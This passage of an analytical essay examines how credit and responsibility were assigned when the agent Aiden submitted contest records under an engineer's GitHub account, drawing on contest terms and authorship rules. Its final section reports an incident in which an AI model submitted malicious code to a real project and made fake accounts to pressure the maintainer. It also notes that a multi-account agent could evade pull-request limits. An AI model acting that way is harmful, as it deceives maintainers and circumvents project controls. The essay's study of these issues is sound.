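A score defined in advance helps the agent as well as the grader. Aiden could see quickly whether a change had worked, and try something else if it hadn't. The agents in *Into the Unknown* also knew the conditions in advance, but no single number showed how close they were to meeting them. They had to judge their own progress, and were often too lenient. In the shadow evaluations, the agents mainly had written criticism to guide them, and they answered it with caveats.

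A wrong explanation also does far less harm in a contest than in a paper, because the code gets the same score whatever reason the write-up gives for an improvement. A paper's readers rely on its account of what the researchers did and why it worked. This is one reason graders with access to the code and logs can reject work whose write-up looks convincing.

Contests and expert-graded tests count failures differently. Most of Aiden's submissions never reached the leaderboard, but these failures didn't lower its position. In *Into the Unknown*, each agent had one submission per question, and every failure counted. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts could lead a contest if each attempt takes little time and compute and the scoring is reliable, but it would fail nine out of ten questions in an expert-graded test.

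## Whose name goes on an agent's submission and who answers for it

All seven of Aiden's Parameter Golf records are listed under dexhunter, the GitHub account of the Weco engineer who built the agent. In the account's profile, the engineer writes that seven entries in the official record directory "are mine", but also credits Aiden as the top contributor and explains that the agent submits under this account. Both statements can be true if "mine" means that the engineer owns the entries and answers for them, while Aiden did the work. During the contest, other entrants had little chance of telling who owned an entry from who did the work.

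### What other entrants could know

Neither *Record*, the write-up of pull request 1736, nor the message attached to the code mentions Aiden or Weco. The summary of pull request 1514, also titled *Record*, refers to "our own PR #1413", where "our" could mean a company, a team or one person using the academic plural.

Other entrants did disclose their use of AI. In March, Lukacf described pull request 702 as fully autonomous research, and nprime06's code for 1787 lists Claude as a co-author. A co-author line shows that a model helped, but it doesn't show who chose the experiments.

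The public link between the account and the agent seems to have come after the contest closed on 30 April. On 12 May OpenAI credited pull request 1060 to dexhunter alone. By 3 June Weco had put a sign-up form online that advertised Aiden as "opening its own PRs" but did not mention dexhunter. Jiang made the connection explicit in his talk on 1 July with a chart, reproduced by AI Engineer, that labels the top contributor "dexhunter (Aiden)". Weco may have told OpenAI privately, or announced the agent earlier somewhere else.

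The account also reviewed rivals' entries, so who was behind it affected more than the scores. In April sunnypatneedi noted that dexhunter had confirmed a scoring bug in pull request 1698 and flagged 1735 as illegal, and concluded that 1738, which built on 1735, was probably void too. It is not clear from these notes which judgements were the engineer's and which were the agent's. This matters more for the claim that 1735 was illegal than for the bug, because anyone can check a bug against the code, while the weight of an opinion on the rules depends more on who holds it.

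Researchers who study AI contributions have the same difficulty. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex open pull requests under the developer's own account. The study therefore identifies AI contributions by bot accounts and by traces of AI tools in titles, descriptions and branch names. By these criteria, pull request 1514 would probably count as human.

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) found visible signs of AI in 1,945 of 23,237 pull requests, or 8.4%. In the ClickHouse project, the share was 68.8%, often because contributors had left Claude's standard markers in place. The true shares could be much higher, since people can use AI privately or delete the markers.

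*AgenTag* (2026) introduces a method that identifies agents by their habits and can learn to identify a new agent from a few labelled examples. Analysing the agents' code changes added almost nothing to its accuracy. A method like this might identify Aiden from the structure of its write-ups, but probably not from its training code.

### What entrants promised

The contest terms OpenAI published required participants to be at least 18 and legal residents of an eligible country, so Aiden could not be a participant. A person could enter on behalf of an employer that knew and consented, and the terms then bound the person, the employer or both. If the engineer entered for Weco, the engineer, Weco or both were answerable for the entries.

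The terms also exclude submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". This more plausibly bans automatic filing than AI-written code, because the phrase appears in a list with lost, late and garbled submissions, and similar wording is common in prize draws, where it stops people from sending in thousands of automatic entries. Even a ban on automatic filing could exclude Aiden's entries, since Aiden opened its own pull requests. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude those entries and perhaps much of the contest, since most submitters used coding agents.

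OpenAI welcomed the use of coding agents and merged eight of Aiden's entries. This does not prove that the terms allowed the entries, because the maintainers may not have known that an agent had filed them. The terms also let OpenAI resolve any ambiguity as it saw fit, and OpenAI did not waive a rule by choosing not to enforce it.

No clause required entrants to disclose their use of AI. The exclusion may have discouraged disclosure, since anyone who announced an autonomous agent would have invited a ruling on whether it was allowed. There is no evidence that Weco kept quiet for this reason.

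Entrants did have to vouch for several other things:

- **Ownership:** they owned the content, had a licence for it or took it from the public domain.
- **Function:** the program ran consistently on eight H100s and worked as described.
- **Honesty:** the submission contained nothing false or misleading.
- **Liability:** they would cover claims that other people brought against OpenAI over its use of the content.

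Entrants could borrow heavily without breaking the ownership rule, because all entrants had to publish their code under the MIT licence, which lets others reuse it if they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI could ask for written proof of ownership. It could also disqualify entrants if they broke the terms, if they tampered with the fairness of the contest, or if a dispute over their participation remained unresolved.

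Answering for pull request 1736 required correcting a faulty data script and addressing leon2k2k2k's doubt about the training data. Either the engineer or Aiden could have corrected the script, which was also in pull request 1769. But the best evidence on the training data is the internally prepared data used to produce the submitted score, and somebody at Weco would have to release that data or vouch for it.

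### A contest for finding people to hire

Attribution mattered more than usual because Parameter Golf was partly a recruitment exercise. According to Runpod, OpenAI could invite standout participants to interview and planned to hire a group in June. The terms also allowed OpenAI to use entrants' data when considering them for jobs. In its retrospective, the company concluded that open-ended challenges can reveal "exceptional machine learning taste and persistence".

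An agent, Aiden, ran the experiments behind the seven records, mostly with ideas from elsewhere, although the records are under the engineer's name and look like evidence of both qualities. The engineer's main achievement was building Aiden. An employer might value that at least as highly, but it is a different skill from the one the leaderboard seems to measure. Jiang called Aiden "the one candidate they couldn't hire", although OpenAI could still have tried to hire the engineer.

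OpenAI had some protection against mistakes of this kind. Under the terms, the leaderboard was "for entertainment purposes only", and the company could offer opportunities regardless of rank. An interviewer would probably ask how a candidate had produced seven records. Other entrants had no such chance, and could spend weeks comparing themselves with what looked like one very productive person.

The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to nearly every name on the leaderboard, because most entrants had help from agents. OpenAI lists attribution among the problems that agents created, but does not explain how it accounted for this problem when choosing whom to interview.

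### Who contributed what to pull request 1514

A leaderboard row lists one name for several kinds of contribution. Pull request 1514 is a useful example because its write-up lists its predecessors. The pull request lowered the training momentum of the Muon optimizer from 0.99 to 0.97 and added an n-gram "tilt", which raises the probability of tokens that followed similar text earlier. The tilt originally had three parts. Aiden switched off two of them because restricting them to earlier text would have removed most of their benefit.

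| Kind of credit | Who has a claim to it |
|---|---|
| Ideas | clarkkev for the base model (1394), abaybektursun for the n-gram tilt (1420), earlier entrants for score-first training |
| Implementation | The same entrants for the code Aiden reused; Aiden for adapting, combining and testing it |
| Compute | Whoever paid for Aiden's H100 node, which neither the write-up nor Jiang's talk makes clear |
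| Design of the agent | The engineer and Weco, along with the developer of the language model behind Aiden |
| Decision to submit | Aiden, by Jiang's account, with Weco's permission to publish |

Credit and responsibility do not always go to the same people. Abaybektursun deserves credit for the n-gram tilt, but would not be to blame if Aiden had combined it with something illegal. Whoever decided to submit the combination would be responsible. If Aiden made that decision, the person closest to having made it is the one who set up Aiden's quality gate and let it publish without asking first.

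Some developers would separate these roles completely. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a proposal by the founder of jPOS, a payment software project, to have contributors send prompts instead of code. The maintainers would refine the prompts and generate the code themselves. The contributor could take credit for the idea, while the maintainers would answer for the code.

Credit can also disappear when other sites report a result. On 10 April the account removed the n-gram tilt from the title of PR #1514, although the summary still credits abaybektursun. CodeSOTA's *PR #1514 · SP8192 + Muon 0.97 + Legal Score-First TTT* mentions the tilt but does not link to abaybektursun's entry. The registry's page for the score, *Merged Parameter Golf PR #1514 reports a 3-seed FineWeb validation result*, lists dexhunter as the only author, and a reader who starts there would not learn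 about Aiden or abaybektursun.

### Leaderboard order and the descent of code

The previous best before 1514 was entry 1493, but the write-up of 1514 uses it only for comparison. CodeSOTA keeps the two relations apart:

| Earlier entry | Relation to 1514 | BPB | Improvement in 1514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1394 | Source of the base model | 1.08563 | 0.00580 |
| 1413 | Direct predecessor, also Aiden's | 1.08279 | 0.00296 |
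| 1493 | Previous best, comparison only | 1.08100 | 0.00117 |

How much credit an entry seems to deserve depends on what it is compared with. Entries 1493 and 1514 both descend from 1394 and improved on it by 0.0046 and 0.0058 BPB, respectively. These gains sum to 0.0104, but the best score fell by only 0.0058 because the two entries were alternatives and their gains were not cumulative.

Comparing each entry with the previous record avoids this double counting, but it also reduces 1514's contribution to 0.0012 and makes the entry look like a small improvement to 1493. Comparing 1514 with 1413, its direct predecessor, shows how much Aiden's latest changes helped, but not how much of the 0.0030 improvement came from the momentum and how much from the tilt, because Aiden changed both.

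### Rules on AI authorship

Associations of journal editors do not accept AI systems as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. It excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and it asks authors who use chatbots to disclose how they used them.

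The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, takes the same position. It adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. This matters for Aiden's entries because Weco stood to gain commercially from the records, and only a person could properly have declared that interest.

Machine-learning conferences have similar rules. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for what the models produced. A paper on Aiden's records could therefore describe the agent's work in detail, but people would have to answer for it.

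The rules of open-source projects vary more. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) classifies them by whether they permit AI contributions, require disclosure and require human involvement. It treats the person who launches an agent as the counterpart of a human author.

The Zig programming language project bans the use of language models for issues, pull requests and comments, even for translating comments (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under this rule, Aiden could not contribute even if a person checked every line.

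The Linux kernel project permits AI assistance, but its guidelines require a human to review the code and add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying the right to submit it. An agent must not add this line. The person who signs answers for the code, and a separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model version.

The argument from accountability is strongest where someone must bear consequences. An agent can explain and correct an error, as may have happened with pull request 1736, but it cannot pay damages or lose its professional reputation as a person can. A human name also guarantees little if that person has barely looked at the work, as was probably the case for many of the leading entrant's logbooks in the ICML reproduction challenge. A useful rule would require somebody who understands the submission well enough to defend or withdraw it.

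### The case for naming the agent anyway

Even if an agent cannot be an author, other researchers need its name on its submissions to follow its record. Suppose an agent and an engineer share an account, and the agent sets seven records in 25 submissions (28%) while the engineer sets one in 15 (7%). Outsiders would see only eight records in 40 submissions (20%), which matches neither one's rate. The 156 merged pull requests on dexhunter's profile already combine Aiden's eight with the engineer's own.

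Naming the agent also helps people trace errors. Anyone who knew that the same agent had prepared 1736 and 1769 would have had good reason to check both for the faulty data script. In this case the shared account gave the same clue, but it would not if several people used Aiden from their own accounts. This could well happen, because Weco's sign-up form offers Aiden to other companies to run privately in their own systems.

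A label on an agent's submission would be more useful if it included the agent's version, the language model behind it and how much people intervened, as well as the agent's name. Aiden rewrites its own prompts and tools, so the version that filed submission 1060 in March may have differed considerably from the one that filed submission 1736 in April.

Maintainers may look less favourably on a submission if the contributor discloses that it came from an agent, and some will reject it outright. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 12 of the 44 documents that take a position on pull requests favour restricting who may submit them, the most common response. Contributors will be more willing to name their agents if projects judge disclosed work on its merits.

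Supportive comments from several accounts may all come from one agent. The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that in a July test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests a user without write access can have open, with exceptions for trusted contributors. An agent with several accounts could get around this limit. Nothing suggests that Aiden used fake accounts in Parameter Golf, and some of the support for its work, such as leon2k2k2k's rerun of 1736, took more effort than posting a comment.
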